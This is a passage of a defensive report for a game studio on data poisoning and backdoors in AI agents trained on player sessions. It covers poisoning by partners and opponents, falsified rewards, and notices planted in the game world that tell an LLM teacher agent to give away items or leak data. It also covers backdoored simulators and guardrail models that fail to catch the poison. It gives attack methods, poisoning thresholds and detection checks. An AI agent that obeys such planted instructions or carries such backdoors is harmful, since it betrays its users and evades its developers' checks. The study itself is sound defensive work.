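Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit on how much poison can stay hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never misbehaved without the cue. Where poison outnumbered clean data, this was true of only 7 of 27 models, and the other 20 misbehaved often enough for ordinary tests to catch them. The training loss didn't show how well the attack had worked. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. One clean-looking test run therefore doesn't prove that a given amount of poison is harmless.

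The main lesson for someone running a game is that a growing dataset doesn't protect against backdoors. A 1% cap lets each contributor supply 100 sessions in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 sessions in a dataset of a million.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to play sessions, because a session may hold 12,000 steps, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. An agent's mistakes also change what it sees next, so one wrong action at a bad moment can ruin a run, but making the agent follow a long sequence of actions chosen by an attacker requires control over many steps. Many agents go through reinforcement learning after imitation, and that later training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened backdoors, but they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later training and left backdoors in agents as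 an open question.

Bühler and Schutera likewise leave open whether three episodes would still be enough in a larger robot dataset. Among the studio's 10,000 sessions, an attacker would need three poisoned sessions if the required number stays constant, or about 93 if the required share does. The studio can test which is closer by having its staff record sessions with a harmless cue and response. It would train one agent on those sessions plus 1,000 clean ones and another on the same sessions plus 10,000 clean ones, repeating each run several times because the outcome can depend on chance.

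### Signs in the logs

| Attack | What the log may contain | Why a reviewer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Frames or actions that don't change, or play that has nothing to do with the instruction | Idle and clumsy players leave similar logs |
| Correct actions with a cue | An object, outfit or mark that nearly always accompanies one action | Each action is right for its situation |
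| False ratings | Votes that contradict other raters or a success check, especially many from one account about similar situations | Often nobody else rated the episode |

The robot-arm attack would be easy to find. Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned episode by repeating one camera image for its full length and giving the arm the same command at every step. A search for constant values would catch that, as would the studio's existing filter for idle players. A poisoner who carries out the wrong task competently is harder to find. It can help to train a model only on other people's sessions and check the steps to which it gives a very low probability, though some of these will be inventive play.

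To detect clean-label poisoning, the studio has to look at many sessions together. It can list the objects and outfits on screen at each step and count how often each one coincides with each action. In the racing example, the mark coincided with acceleration 100% of the time, compared with 46% for the game as a whole. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the studio should count separate occasions rather than frames. An item that appears on ten occasions has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of coinciding with acceleration every time by accident, so a game with 10,000 such items would produce about four false alarms. A mark that exists only in the recorded image won't be in any list of objects. If the server also logs the state of the game, the studio can redraw the frame from that state and compare the two images. A repeated difference in one spot suggests tampering.

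Rando and Tramèr point out that developers collect harmful requests on purpose, to teach a model to refuse them, so finding some in the rating data is no sign of an attack. The pattern that Hillel and colleagues used is more distinctive, because the user's prompt contains the answer that the user then votes for. In a game, the equivalent would be a player who repeatedly sets up the same situation and approves only when the agent fails. To reveal this pattern, a log must store each vote together with the instruction and events before it.

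## Corrupting an agent by playing with or against it

A participant can corrupt an agent just by how they act as its partner or opponent, which is called implicit poisoning. When an agent learns by reinforcement among other players, their behaviour helps determine which of its actions are rewarded. A participant can therefore change what the agent learns without breaking any rules, tampering with the logs, giving false demonstrations or rating anything.

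### How a partner changes what pays off

Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s while its partner takes action b, and the game gives the agent a reward of R(s, a, b). The agent can't choose b, so over many sessions it experiences an average reward of

R̄(s, a) = Σ π₁(b | s) R(s, a, b)

where π₁(b | s) is the probability that the partner takes action b in that situation, and the sum covers everything the partner might do. The partner affects what happens next in the same way. For the agent, a new habit in its partner is no different from a new rule in the game, and an attacker who altered the simulator's mechanics could produce the same effect.

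Imitation learning is vulnerable too, because human demonstrators also adapt to their partners. If Ana keeps changing her mind about where the bridge should go, Ben may start waiting, and an agent that copies him will wait as well. A reviewer who investigated Ben would find that he had played honestly.

Unlike a replayed recording, such as those in the Playhouse, a live partner can react to the agent and therefore reward or punish particular responses.

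Implicit poisoning is easy to confuse with an attack on an agent that has finished training. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes one such attack. Adam Gleave of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues trained simulated stick figures to play two-player games, then trained other figures to beat them. The new players learned to win reliably in less than 3% of the time their victims had spent training, but they didn't play well. In a football game, the goalkeeper dropped to the ground and wiggled its legs, and the striker fell over. Victims performed far better when they couldn't see the opponent, so the strange movements seem to have caused the failures.

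Gleave and his colleagues call this behaviour an adversarial policy. The victim's weights stayed fixed during the attacks, so nobody had poisoned it. But when the researchers trained the victims further against the strange opponents, the opponents had to go back to familiar tricks such as tripping. That remedy requires an agent to learn from hostile play. The researchers controlled the hostile players, whereas a studio that trained its agent on hostile play from the public would give an implicit poisoner a chance to corrupt it.

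### The smallest change that works

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a precise problem. An attacker controls the partner of a learning agent, the victim. The partner has a default policy π₁⁰, which is how it would normally behave, and the attacker has a target policy that the victim should end up with. The attacker then looks for a new partner policy π₁ that solves

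minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰)

subject to the target policy beating every alternative by at least e

The cost measures how far the partner's action probabilities move from their default values across all situations. A low cost means the partner still looks fairly normal. The second line compares the total rewards the victim would earn with the new partner. The victim's choices have to match the target only in situations it actually reaches. The margin e allows for a victim that learns imperfectly and may end up with a policy slightly worse than the best one.

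The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training, because the developer already trains the victim to respond well to its partner. If the developer trains on recorded sessions instead, the attacker can behave this way during those sessions.

Their simplest example has a single move. The partner can take action A, which it usually takes, or action B. The victim can take A, take B or do nothing. It earns 1 for matching the partner, r (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. In the studio's game, A and B could be the two banks of the river. The helper agent earns the full reward for going to the same bank as its partner and a smaller one for waiting. The attacker wants the helper to wait.

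If the partner takes A with probability q, the helper earns on average

- q for taking A
- 1 − q for taking B
- r for doing nothing.

Doing nothing must beat both of the others by e, so q has to satisfy

1 − r + e ≤ q ≤ r − e

Some value of q can do this only if r is at least 0.5 + e. With r = 0.7 and e = 0.1, the partner must take its usual action between 40% and 60% of the time. Taking it 60% of the time is the smallest change from the default of 100%. This makes cooperation so unreliable that the helper gets more reward by waiting, even though the attacker never shows it how to stand idle. In the log, the attacker looks like a player who is hard to predict.

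An attacker who could change the rewards would have a much easier job. Raising the reward for doing nothing from 0.7 to 1.1 would be enough, and the partner would not have to behave differently.

### How many sessions the attacker needs

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, the victim has only one partner. A public game has many, and the following arithmetic extends the example to that case. Suppose that all other partners always take the usual action, that every session contains the same number of these choices, and that the helper can't tell partners apart. If the attacker supplies a share f of the sessions and always takes the unusual action, the helper meets the usual action in a share 1 − f of its choices. That must be no more than r − e, so the attacker needs

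f ≥ 1 − r + e

With the same numbers as before, this is 40% of sessions, far more than a single player could account for in a popular game. The attacker can also take the unusual action too often. With more than 60% of sessions, they would sometimes have to take the usual action, or the helper would begin to learn that matching the unusual one earns nearly as much reward as waiting.

In a rare situation that only the attacker creates, however, the attacker supplies all the data and needs to take the unusual action only 40% of the time. In the flooded mine, where the attacker in the earlier example supplied 98% of the steps, the attacker would need to take it about 41% of the time. The helper might then stop cooperating in the mine but work normally everywhere else.

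If the helper can identify its partner by a name or an outfit, it may learn to distrust only the attacker. This does little harm until other players wear the same outfit, which then acts as a backdoor trigger and makes the helper distrust them too.

Under the formula, the risk also depends on the reward for waiting. If waiting earns 0.9, the attacker needs only 20% of sessions. If it earns less than 0.6, no partner can make waiting the best choice by a margin of 0.1. A studio could make this attack harder by lowering the reward for waiting, but the helper may then act when it should wait.

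### Why a hard problem offers little protection

Few games are this simple. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that, in general, deciding whether any partner behaviour can force a given target policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the game grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof converts a standard logic puzzle into a game that can be attacked successfully exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

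The difficulty arises because the partner's behaviour changes both how much reward the victim receives in each situation and how often the victim ends up in that situation. The two effects multiply, so an attacker can't work them out separately.

This result is about the worst case, though, and an attacker needs to find only one attack on one game. If the partner affects the victim's rewards but not what happens next, and the victim continues to visit every situation, the problem is easy to solve. In other games, the attacker can search for an attack by trial and improvement. Mohammadi and colleagues' method treats the frequency of each situation as fixed, solves the resulting easy problem, changes the partner's behaviour slightly, and recalculates the frequencies. On a laptop, 200 rounds take about 8 seconds in one test game and a minute and a half in the other.

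A studio that wants to prove that no partner could teach its helper a particular bad behavior must also solve the same hard problem.

The two laptop games were small. In the first, an agent moved between nine positions and earned points for choosing the same direction as its partner. By default, the partner always went left, and the attacker wanted the victim always to go right. In the second, the victim managed a warehouse's stock while the attacker controlled customer demand. In both games, the search could find attacks that changed the partner's behaviour much less than cruder attacks did, such as making the partner always go right.

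The researchers also mixed the attacker's behaviour with the partner's normal behaviour in varying proportions. As the attacker's share shrank, forcing the learner into the target policy became harder, as the calculation for the public game suggests. A less precise learner was also harder to control, because the attacker had to make the target policy beat the alternatives by a wider margin.

They then used neural networks in a game where the victim earns more the closer it gets to a goal, and the attacker tries to make it stop short. In one version, both players move along a line, so the attacker can block the victim. In the other, they move on a plane, and the victim loses points when the attacker comes near. On the plane, attackers that put enough weight on success kept victims at almost exactly the intended average distance from the goal. The attack worked better when the penalty for being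 near the attacker was larger, so games in which players strongly affect each other's rewards may be more vulnerable.

Training each hostile partner took less than 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker also may not need a good copy of the victim. A partner trained against a network with random, unchanging weights did about as well on the plane as one trained against a learning victim, but it did worse on the line.

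These experiments show that the attack is possible, but not that one player among thousands could carry it out. The victims trained only with the hostile partner, and the laptop method required a full description of the game's rewards and rules.

### Teaching a backdoor by losing on purpose

An opponent's movements can also trigger a backdoor. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in four simulated contests, including races and sumo wrestling. They assumed that a customer had outsourced the whole training job to the attacker or downloaded a finished agent, which gave the attacker far more power than a player would have.

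The researchers trained one network to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They recorded matches in which a program switched from the first network to the second when the opponent showed a cue, and used behavioural cloning to merge the two into a single victim network. The cue was a short spell of standing still, which people watching the matches could not pick out. It cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the game with the largest fall, most of the former wins became draws, and the victim lost fewer matches than before. The researchers then trained the victims further on 1,000 normal matches. When the cue appeared, the retrained victims' win rate was about 7 to 15 points higher than before in three games but 5 points lower in the fourth.

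*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a similar backdoor without controlling the training. Developers often download ready-made opponents for their agents to practise against, and the attacker supplies one. This opponent makes only legal moves and can't see or alter the victim's weights, rewards or observations.

For most of a match, this opponent tries to win. Now and then it shows a cue, again a brief pause, and checks the victim's response. If the victim happens to respond as the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose; otherwise, it goes back to playing normally. The victim's own learning method then reinforces the wanted response to the cue, because that response really has led to more reward. To recognise the response, the opponent uses a small network that infers the victim's moves from what any player could see, with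 an accuracy above 99.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in three Atari games with two common learning methods. Some victims saw only the last ten frames, while others also had a memory of earlier ones. The results for one of the methods, PPO, were:

| Game | Attack success rate, last ten frames only | Attack success rate, with memory | Victim's score with memory, no cue | Same, cue filling 10% of opponent's steps | Same, cue filling 30% |
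|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The attack success rate here is the percentage of cues, not test runs, that produced the response. In Surround, a victim with memory made that response only 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent, so the cue clearly caused it. Memory probably helps the attack because the victim has to connect its response with a reward that arrives later.

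The paper's summary reports a peak attack success rate above 90% and a score loss of 80%. Only one of the twelve combinations of game, method and network exceeded 90%, and victims without memory responded to between 31% and 67% of cues. The largest score losses also required an opponent that spent 30% of its steps on the cue.

The summary also mentions "only 3% data corruption", which is easy to misread. The 3% is the chance that the opponent starts a cue at each step of normal play. On average, the opponent starts one after about 33 such steps, and a long match can contain dozens. In the main tests, this was the victim's only opponent, so the attacker took part in 100% of the sessions.

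Liu and colleagues argue that the attack still works when the victim trains with a variety of players. Their evidence comes from a four-player game with one attacker, and from victims that later trained against normal opponents. Neither test measures what happens if the attacker plays in only 1% of matches, which a studio with a public game would most want to know.

The four-player game is still useful because one version puts the attacker and the victim on the same team. In that version, the attacker instead punished the victim for not responding to the cue. The victim learned to respond to 41.7% of cues, and its average score fell from 10.0 to 3.3 when cues filled 30% of the attacker's steps. Without cues, it scored 10.0, compared with 12.1 for a victim trained without the attack. A helper agent could therefore pick up a backdoor from a teammate as well as from an opponent, though it might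 perform slightly worse even when no cues are present.

A human player could in principle follow the same plan, but an agent needs a great many matches to learn a game. A program that plays all day is a more realistic threat in a public game, and a downloaded opponent plays as often as the developer runs it. An agent that trains by self-play, against copies of itself, encounters neither.

The attacks left some traces. In Pong, victims without memory scored 15.3 without the cue, while a normally trained network scored 18.9. When the researchers lowered the chance of starting a cue from 3% to 1%, this difference almost vanished, but the attack success rate barely changed. In Surround, even the 1% setting lengthened the average training match from 1,241 to 1,837 steps, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable differences in the training statistics. A studio would need a comparable run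 with trusted opponents to notice such a change.

The order of events is a more specific sign. An agent that stands idle at a critical moment should usually lose ground. If one opponent repeatedly does badly right after the agent stands idle, that opponent may be losing on purpose to reward the mistake. The studio can check this by listing short sequences of agent actions and measuring how the score changes in the seconds after each one. It should then compare the results for each account or program with those for everyone else on the same sequences. Weak players will cause some false alarms, but they should also lose ground after the agent's good moves.

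Removing the backdoor is harder than spotting the pattern. In Surround, the victim with memory responded to 83.2% of cues at first and still responded to 69.5% after 128,000 further steps against normal opponents.

### When poisoning is impossible or costly

Some behaviours are much harder to teach than others. Mohammadi and colleagues derived a minimum amount by which an attacker must change the partner's behaviour for any attack to succeed. This minimum rises with the reward that the victim gives up by following the target policy with a normal partner. An attacker may therefore need to change the partner only slightly to teach a behaviour that is almost as good as the best alternative, but must change it a lot to teach an obviously harmful one. Hillel and colleagues' experiments with false votes suggested a similar pattern.

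More is known about attackers who alter recorded rewards than about those who only play. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, studied two agents that learn opposite sides of a game from the same log. The agents look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing policy alone. The attacker edits the rewards in the log so that the agents find a false equilibrium. The attacker has to make this the only equilibrium, since the agents might otherwise settle on another.

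In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a pair of fixed policies is the only equilibrium exactly when, in every situation, either player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The attacker can write this condition as a list of simple inequalities and use standard software to find the smallest set of edits that satisfies them.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how much data an attacker must falsify. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and no fixed pair of moves is an equilibrium. To get both agents always to play rock, an attacker only has to make playing paper against rock look worse than a draw for both players, because scissors already loses to rock. With a margin of 0.1, paper's average reward against rock must fall from 1 to −0.1. If every recorded reward has to stay between −1 and 1, falsifying one record can lower the total by at most 2, so the attacker must falsify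 at least 55% of the records of paper against rock. A player who can falsify only their own matches would rarely have that many, except in a situation that few others enter.

Cautious learners are harder to attack because they put a range around each estimated reward to allow for error, and the attacker has to move the whole range past the threshold. The range is wide when there are few records, so in a rare situation the attacker may control most of the data but need to make larger changes. If the range is wide enough, the attacker may not be able to move it far enough while keeping rewards within the permitted limits.

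Wu and colleagues' attacker edits a finished log, which an ordinary player usually can't do. In a longer game, two colluding players might get a similar result within the rules if one of them used a strong opening and then lost on purpose, making the opening look bad. Whether this works would depend on how many honest matches contain the same opening.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for a general test of whether reward poisoning can succeed with limited tampering. They studied linear decision processes, in which a list of numbers called features describes each action in each situation. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the probabilities of what happens next also depend linearly on them.

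Shared features limit which moves an attacker can make an agent prefer. Suppose a game describes each move only by its speed, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and sets the reward to θ times the speed. The fastest move is best if θ is positive, and the slowest is best if θ is negative. No value of θ makes the middle speed better than both of the others, so an attacker can't make an agent that models rewards this way prefer it by changing θ. Adding a second feature that marks the middle speed removes this protection.

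The test searches for false reward weights that meet three conditions:

- In every situation the target policy reaches, its action beats all others by a margin ε.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions stay the same.
- The weights stay below a fixed size.

The second condition matters because it means the attack has no cost whenever the agent does what the attacker intends. If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can force the target policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise, the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the agent uses an ordinary learning method with no special defences.

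For an attacker who doesn't know the game's rewards in advance, the paper derives a total amount of tampering that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, under further assumptions about the game and the learner. A hundred times as many episodes would then need only about 32 times as much tampering, so longer training would require less tampering per episode.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training networks to describe each task in linear terms. When the test predicted that an attack would succeed, the victim learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases, which a studio relying on the test would have considered safe. The test's result for the same task could also change between training runs, because the network learned a different description each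 time. The researchers offer no guarantee for the original, non-linear task.

Passing the test wouldn't rule out implicit poisoning, because the test covers only false rewards. A partner can change the agent's rewards only as far as the game allows, but can also lead the agent into different situations. The studio can test for this more directly by training small helper agents with scripted partners, some of which behave erratically near the river. It could make the erratic partners 1%, 5%, 20% and then 40% of all partners, and measure how often the trained helper stands idle with a normal partner. It should repeat the experiment in a part of the map that few players visit, where the helper may stop cooperating even when erratic partners account for far less than 40% of all sessions.

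## Content that participants plant in the world

In environment poisoning, a participant plants content or alters the world's mechanics to corrupt the data that a developer collects there. Unlike a hostile partner, who has to be present in every session they corrupt, a notice or tool left in the world can keep corrupting data after its maker has logged off, because every later visitor may come across it.

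The attack is most direct when an AI agent collects the training data. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly have a large, capable model (the teacher) carry out tasks, record what it does, and train a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on the recordings. A human player would probably ignore a notice that gives orders to AI helpers, but a teacher built on a language model may follow it.

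### From a notice to a second agent

Suppose the studio with the building game has a teacher play its public levels overnight. A participant puts up a notice by the river, with an instruction for AI helpers to leave the group's tools in a chest that the participant owns. The attack then has four stages:

1. The teacher comes across the notice while building a bridge.
2. It follows the instruction and puts the tools in the chest.
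3. It finishes the bridge anyway, so the session passes the studio's success check and the filter keeps it.
4. The studio trains the helper agent on the session, and the helper learns to give up the tools when it sees the notice.

The participant never touches the dataset. How much poison reaches it depends on the first three stages:

poisoned sessions = N × m × c × k

where N is the number of sessions, m is the share in which the teacher meets the notice, c is the share of those in which it obeys, and k is the share of the obedient sessions that the filter keeps. With 10,000 sessions, m = 4%, c = 50% and k = 80%, the dataset ends up with 160 poisoned sessions. If the teacher obeys only one time in twenty, there are 16, and if it never obeys there are none. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a related attack on an agent's stored rules,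 which cannot begin unless the agent follows the planted instruction.

The studio can measure all three shares by posting its own notice with a harmless request, such as jumping twice. k will probably not help much, because a success check tests only whether the bridge stands, and a teacher that gives away the tools after laying the last plank still passes.

### The experiments in Malice in Agentland

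Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this kind of attack on agents that use software tools and websites. They compared three threat models:

- **Direct poisoning:** the attacker supplies training sessions and can write anything in them.
- **A backdoored base model:** the attacker releases a ready-made model with a backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data.
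- **Environment poisoning:** the attacker controls only a web page or tool that a teacher uses while collecting sessions.

A participant in a game most resembles the attacker who controls a page or tool. In most of the tests, the attacker wanted the trained agent to send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server.

The researchers used two standard benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. The attacker controlled one of the tools and added an instruction to the text that tool returned. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on test websites, and the attacker hid an instruction in a part of the page that software reads but people don't see.

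Poisoned web sessions passed a fairly demanding two-stage filter. Hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities browsed the sites. Every four steps, another model inferred a goal the explorer might have had, and a separate model kept only the sessions that made sense for that goal.

Boisvert and colleagues then trained students with 7 or 8 billion weights and showed them the same planted instruction during testing:

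| | Tool use (τ-Bench) | Web (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 conversations (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 steps (2.3%) |
| Attack success rate before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success rate after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success rate before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success rate after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

An untrained student is already vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, so poisoning accounts only for the increases over the rates before training, from 17% to 100% and from 41% to about 92%.

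In this experiment, the planted instruction was also the trigger. The researchers did not test whether a harmless object near the instruction, such as the post the notice hung on, could later trigger misbehavior in a student by itself. On this evidence, the studio's attacker would need the notice to be in place when the finished helper passes by.

A developer would see no sign of a problem in the task scores. The student improved greatly with training, and the poisoned tool-use model did about as well as the same model trained on clean conversations, which completed 41.7% of tasks.

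### How few examples were enough

To find the smallest effective amount of poison, Boisvert and colleagues used direct poisoning, where they could set the number exactly. The tool-use results changed abruptly:

| Poisoned conversations, alongside about 4,000 clean ones | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | about 1% |
| 100 | 97% |

A studio that saw almost no effect from 80 poisoned sessions would be badly wrong to conclude that 100 were safe. The exact cutoff may also vary by chance between training runs. Because the amount of clean data stayed the same, these results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters.

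On the web benchmark, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect, and poisoning 454 steps (1% of the total) gave an attack success rate of 99.1%.

With 5% of conversations poisoned, a model with 3 billion weights performed the harmful action in 47% of tests, while larger models with 7, 14 and 32 billion did so in more than 99%. The backdoor also carried over to a different job. After training on poisoned retail conversations, the 7-billion model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, compared with 1% for the 3-billion model. If a studio uses one model in several games, poison from one game could therefore affect the others.

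With 5% of web steps poisoned, a cue in ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, while a cue of similar length that looked like random codes worked 8.4% of the time. A filter that searches for gibberish would therefore catch mainly the weaker attacks.

The kind of harm also mattered. When the attack aimed to send the agent to another website rather than make it leak data, it succeeded in 69% of tests, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which ordinary testing would probably expose. Attacks that let the agent finish its job were better hidden, and those sessions are also the most likely to pass a success filter.

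### Guardrail models as a filter

A guardrail model is a language model that developers use to flag harmful text. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the environment-poisoned data to see whether a careful developer would have caught the attack:

| Guardrail model | Web: poison caught | Web: clean data flagged | Tool use: poison caught | Tool use: clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
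| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard did well on the web data, but its score on tool use was barely better than flagging conversations at random. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged addresses and card numbers, which are common in customer-service conversations. The researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the message that contained the planted instruction. A studio that discarded every session containing a flagged message might remove more of the poison, but with GPT-OSS-Safeguard it would also lose about half of its clean data.

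Direct poisoning was even harder to catch because those examples contained an innocent-looking cue and no instruction. None of the four models caught more than 7.8% of these examples on either benchmark.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter would leave enough poison to do damage. They write that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples would remain after AprielGuard had removed 69.3%. That rate would leave about 381 (372 corresponds to 70%), but both numbers are above the 225 that had some effect in the direct-poisoning test. In the tool-use data, 158 of 200 poisoned conversations would remain, well above the 100 that were enough to do damage in that setting.

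This is an estimate, however, because no student was trained on the filtered data and the thresholds come from attacks with a different cue. On the web, 372 also falls between the number that barely worked and the 454 that worked almost every time, so the remaining attack could be weak or strong.

Guardrails that monitored the trained agent did little better. The researchers set two of them to stop a task as soon as they flagged something. On tool-use tasks, the attack still succeeded every time. On web tasks, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, and Granite Guardian didn't lower it at all.

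These models have difficulty because they classify messages mostly one at a time. Sending customer data to a server may be legitimate work or theft, depending on the conversation. Game actions are even more ambiguous because players routinely put tools in chests. To judge such an action, a reviewer needs to know what the agent's partner had asked for and who owned the chest.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

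Further training on clean data may not remove the poison. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on models in which they had planted a strong backdoor, using 50% poisoned data for tool use and 25% for the web. After training on up to 5,000 clean examples, the tool-use model still leaked data in more than 90% of tests. The web model's clean data came from the same source as its original training set, with the poison taken out, and the attack still worked every time.

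The tool-use model received fairly light treatment, though. Two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32 amount to about 310 weight updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor.

Heavier clean training can weaken a backdoor much more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three backdoored software-engineering agents 3,000 updates on clean sessions, and attack success fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning afterwards changed those rates by at most one percentage point in the main test. For one model size, the final rate rose from 20% to 76% when the attacker prepared the backdoor to survive later training, but this requires control of the original model, which a participant in a game does not have.

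Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward for completing the task. The agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. This is to be expected, because the trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never performed the harmful action or lost reward for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the reward would have depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

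The clean training started from directly poisoned models, and the reinforcement learning apparently did too. Neither experiment tested a backdoor that a teacher had picked up from its surroundings. But backdoors can last through a lot of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text survived imitation training, preference training and reinforcement learning.

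Checking the model's weights for the backdoor did not help either. A method called Watch the Weights finds the main directions in which training changed a model, then flags tasks that use those directions in an unusual way. In Boisvert and colleagues' test, it flagged all the attacks, but also 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal tasks came from other data, so it flagged legitimate airline tasks as unusual.

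### Levels and mods that contain code

An attacker who writes part of the game's code can teach a backdoor even to an agent that can't read and so couldn't be persuaded by a notice. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who releases a simulator in which other people train agents by reinforcement learning. The attacker can't see or change the agent's rewards, which the victim calculates separately, and can interfere only when the simulator receives an action and returns the next observation.

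The attack, called Daze, relies on a fact about nearly every task. If Q(s, a) is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, then

max Q(s, a) ≥ average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

and the two sides are equal only if every action is equally good. Acting at random is therefore a punishment almost everywhere, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the task is to use it.

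Occasionally the simulator shows the agent a cue. If the agent takes any action other than the attacker's target action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its reward. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the cue and lets the agent choose again, as though nothing had happened. The agent learns to take the target action whenever it sees the cue.

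The simulator doesn't carry out the target action during training, so a driving agent can learn to accelerate on cue without ever crashing as a result. This makes Daze more dangerous than implicit poisoning, where a partner had to change their behaviour a great deal to teach an obviously harmful habit. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, as long as acting at random is never the best policy, an agent that learns the corrupted task perfectly will always take the target action on cue and will also perform the original task perfectly.

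In practice, agents came close to this. The table gives the share of situations containing the cue in which the agent took the target action, and the poison rate counts the steps on which the cue appeared:

| Tasks | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 1% | 92.4% to 98.5% |
| Four Atari games | 0.3% | 97.6% to 99.9% |

The simulator had to randomise few additional steps, 0.3% of the total in one of the MuJoCo tasks and at most 0.23% in the Atari games. Without the cue, the poisoned agents mostly scored close to clean agents, and sometimes higher. In the MuJoCo tasks, the cue was an artificial signal that the researchers added to the agent's observations. Such a signal is easier to learn than an object in a scene. In the Atari games, the cue was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen.

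The researchers also trained agents for two real robots, using depth-camera images. When the cue was present, one robot drove into an intersection and crashed, and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was delivering. These runs were demonstrations, and the success rates of 92% to 93% for the two tasks come from simulation.

For a studio, the danger depends on what a contribution can do to the link between an agent's action and its effect:

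| Contribution | What its maker controls | Does the attack apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Level made of fixed blocks | What the agent sees and where it can go | No, though the level can still contain a notice |
| Level with scripts or logic blocks | Some consequences of actions | Possibly, if a script can detect an agent's action and override it |
| Mod or plug-in that runs code in the game | Often how the game handles actions | Yes, if the studio trains the agent with it installed |
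| Complete environment | Mechanics, and often the rewards | Yes, but changing the rewards may be simpler |

The attack also requires the agent to learn by reinforcement inside the contribution. If people record demonstrations there instead, they will notice that the controls have stopped working, and some will complain.

The agents that Rathbun and colleagues attacked trained only in the corrupted simulator, whereas a single user-made level would be one of many. If that level supplied 2% of the training steps and showed its cue on 1% of them, the cue would appear on 0.02% of all steps, a fifteenth of the lowest rate they report in their main results. That might be too low for the attack to work. But unpoisoned levels wouldn't dilute the cue, which would still appear 2,000 times in 10 million steps.

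Some developers already train on environments made by outsiders. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) introduced an open platform where anyone can share reinforcement learning environments, including games. The company later counted more than 400 environments and more than 80 reviewed implementations. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* describes a plan to train the company's next large model, INTELLECT-3, on data from contributed environments. Nobody has reported a malicious environment on the platform, but this is close to what Rathbun and colleagues warn about.

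A simulator can be a neural network that predicts what will happen next, in which case there may be no suspicious code to find. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies attackers who plant backdoors in the weights of such networks before other people use them to train or guide agents.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect their code, but they admit that inspection can miss things. The attack is hard to spot from its effects because developers often disturb actions and observations on purpose to make agents more robust. Several existing defences also need clean data for comparison, which a victim who has only the corrupted simulator can't produce.

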